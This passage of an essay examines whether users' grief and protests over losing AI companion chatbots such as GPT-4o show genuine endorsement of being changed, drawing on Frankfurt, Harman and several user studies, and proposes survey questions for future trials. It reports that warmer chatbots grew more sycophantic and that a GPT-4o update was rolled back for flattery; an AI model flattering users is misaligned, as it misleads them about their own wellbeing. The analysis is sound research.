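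Distress at losing a companion could be evidence of endorsement. Frankfurt thought that people who care about something want to keep wanting it. Someone who spends weeks trying to get a companion back seems to care about it much more than the evening reader may care about her videos. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai summarises.

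But missing a companion is different from wanting to go on missing it. A smoker can be miserable without cigarettes and still hope the craving will pass. To apply Frankfurt's test, researchers would need to ask users whether they would be sorry if their wish for the companion faded. Some might find the idea unbearable, as a bereaved person might hate the thought of no longer caring about the dead, while others might be glad to lose the wish.

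Grief can also show that users would rather keep the companion than lose it, but not whether they would have been better off never having had it. Users of GPT-4o could sincerely grieve and still think they would have been better off spending their evenings with friends. Harman argued that attachment can make later gladness about a choice reasonable without showing that the choice was right, and grief that comes from attachment doesn't show that either.

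Many of the protests were also about losing the choice of companion rather than about the companion's value. One user complained, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found that 52 percent of posts describing the change as forced on users mentioned rights, compared with about 15 percent of other posts, though only 31 posts described it that way. Those 31 posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. A person can object to a company making the choice for her and still have doubts about the habit it interrupted.

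The reasons people gave are better evidence of endorsement than their distress is. Someone who valued GPT-4o's creative ideas approved of an activity and could point to the work it had helped with. Another user in Lai's sample called the connection between humans and AI "a bond that matters", which comes close to approving of the attachment itself. A user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) seems to approve of having been changed, saying that the model's warmth "changed my daily life" and comparing its loss to losing a companion.

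The strongest of these reasons rest on standards people held before they used the chatbot. One of Lai's users wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. Presumably they already wanted to be free of both, so the chatbot didn't give them the standard they judged it by. They could still be wrong about what made them better. Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit from warmth, but they studied the general population for a month, and a chatbot could help a few people greatly without changing the average much.

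Chatbots also pose a problem that feeds do not, because they can take part in the user's judgment of them. A user who wonders whether she depends too much on her companion may ask it. Kirk and colleagues found that steering the model towards relationships made it more sycophantic, or readier to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting they tried to 89 percent at the warmest. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes a user who reported that GPT-5 itself had told them it was not the same companion.

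A user's endorsement would deserve more trust if she had also discussed the relationship with somebody other than the companion chatbot. The chatbot could give good reasons when she asks whether the relationship is good for her, and people often ask friends the same question about a friendship. But a friend can be hurt, bored or honest, and other friends will notice if that friend gives bad advice.

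### The question these studies leave out

None of these studies systematically measured whether users approved of having been changed. Kirk and colleagues came closest when they asked people at the end of the main trial whether their relationship with the chatbot had changed, whether they would miss it, and whether they had become more or less likely to seek AI companionship. They didn't ask whether people were glad of the change. More than 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study, but this doesn't show that they approved of how it had changed them.

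Guingrich and Graziano asked whether the chatbot had helped or harmed people's relationships. Zhang and colleagues asked users to describe their relationships with chatbots and to rate their own lives. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Some users approved of change in their posts about GPT-4o, but those posts come only from people who chose to write about it.

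A trial like Kirk and colleagues' could easily include the missing question. Before using the chatbot, participants described their ideal AI assistant and said whether relationships between humans and AI were acceptable. After the trial, the researchers explained its purpose to them. They could then have told each participant how warm they had made her chatbot and how such warmth tends to affect demand for AI companionship, and asked whether she approved of any such change in herself. Comparing her answers before and after the trial would show whether she had changed her mind about human-AI relationships as well as about the chatbot.

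Some months after participants lost access to the chatbot, the researchers could ask them again whether they approved of wanting more AI companionship. If people who had used warm versions approved, though many of them had disapproved at the start, the chatbot would probably have changed both the desire and the standard by which they judged it. If the people who approved were the same ones who had approved at the start, their endorsement would be more independent of the chatbot than critics fear.
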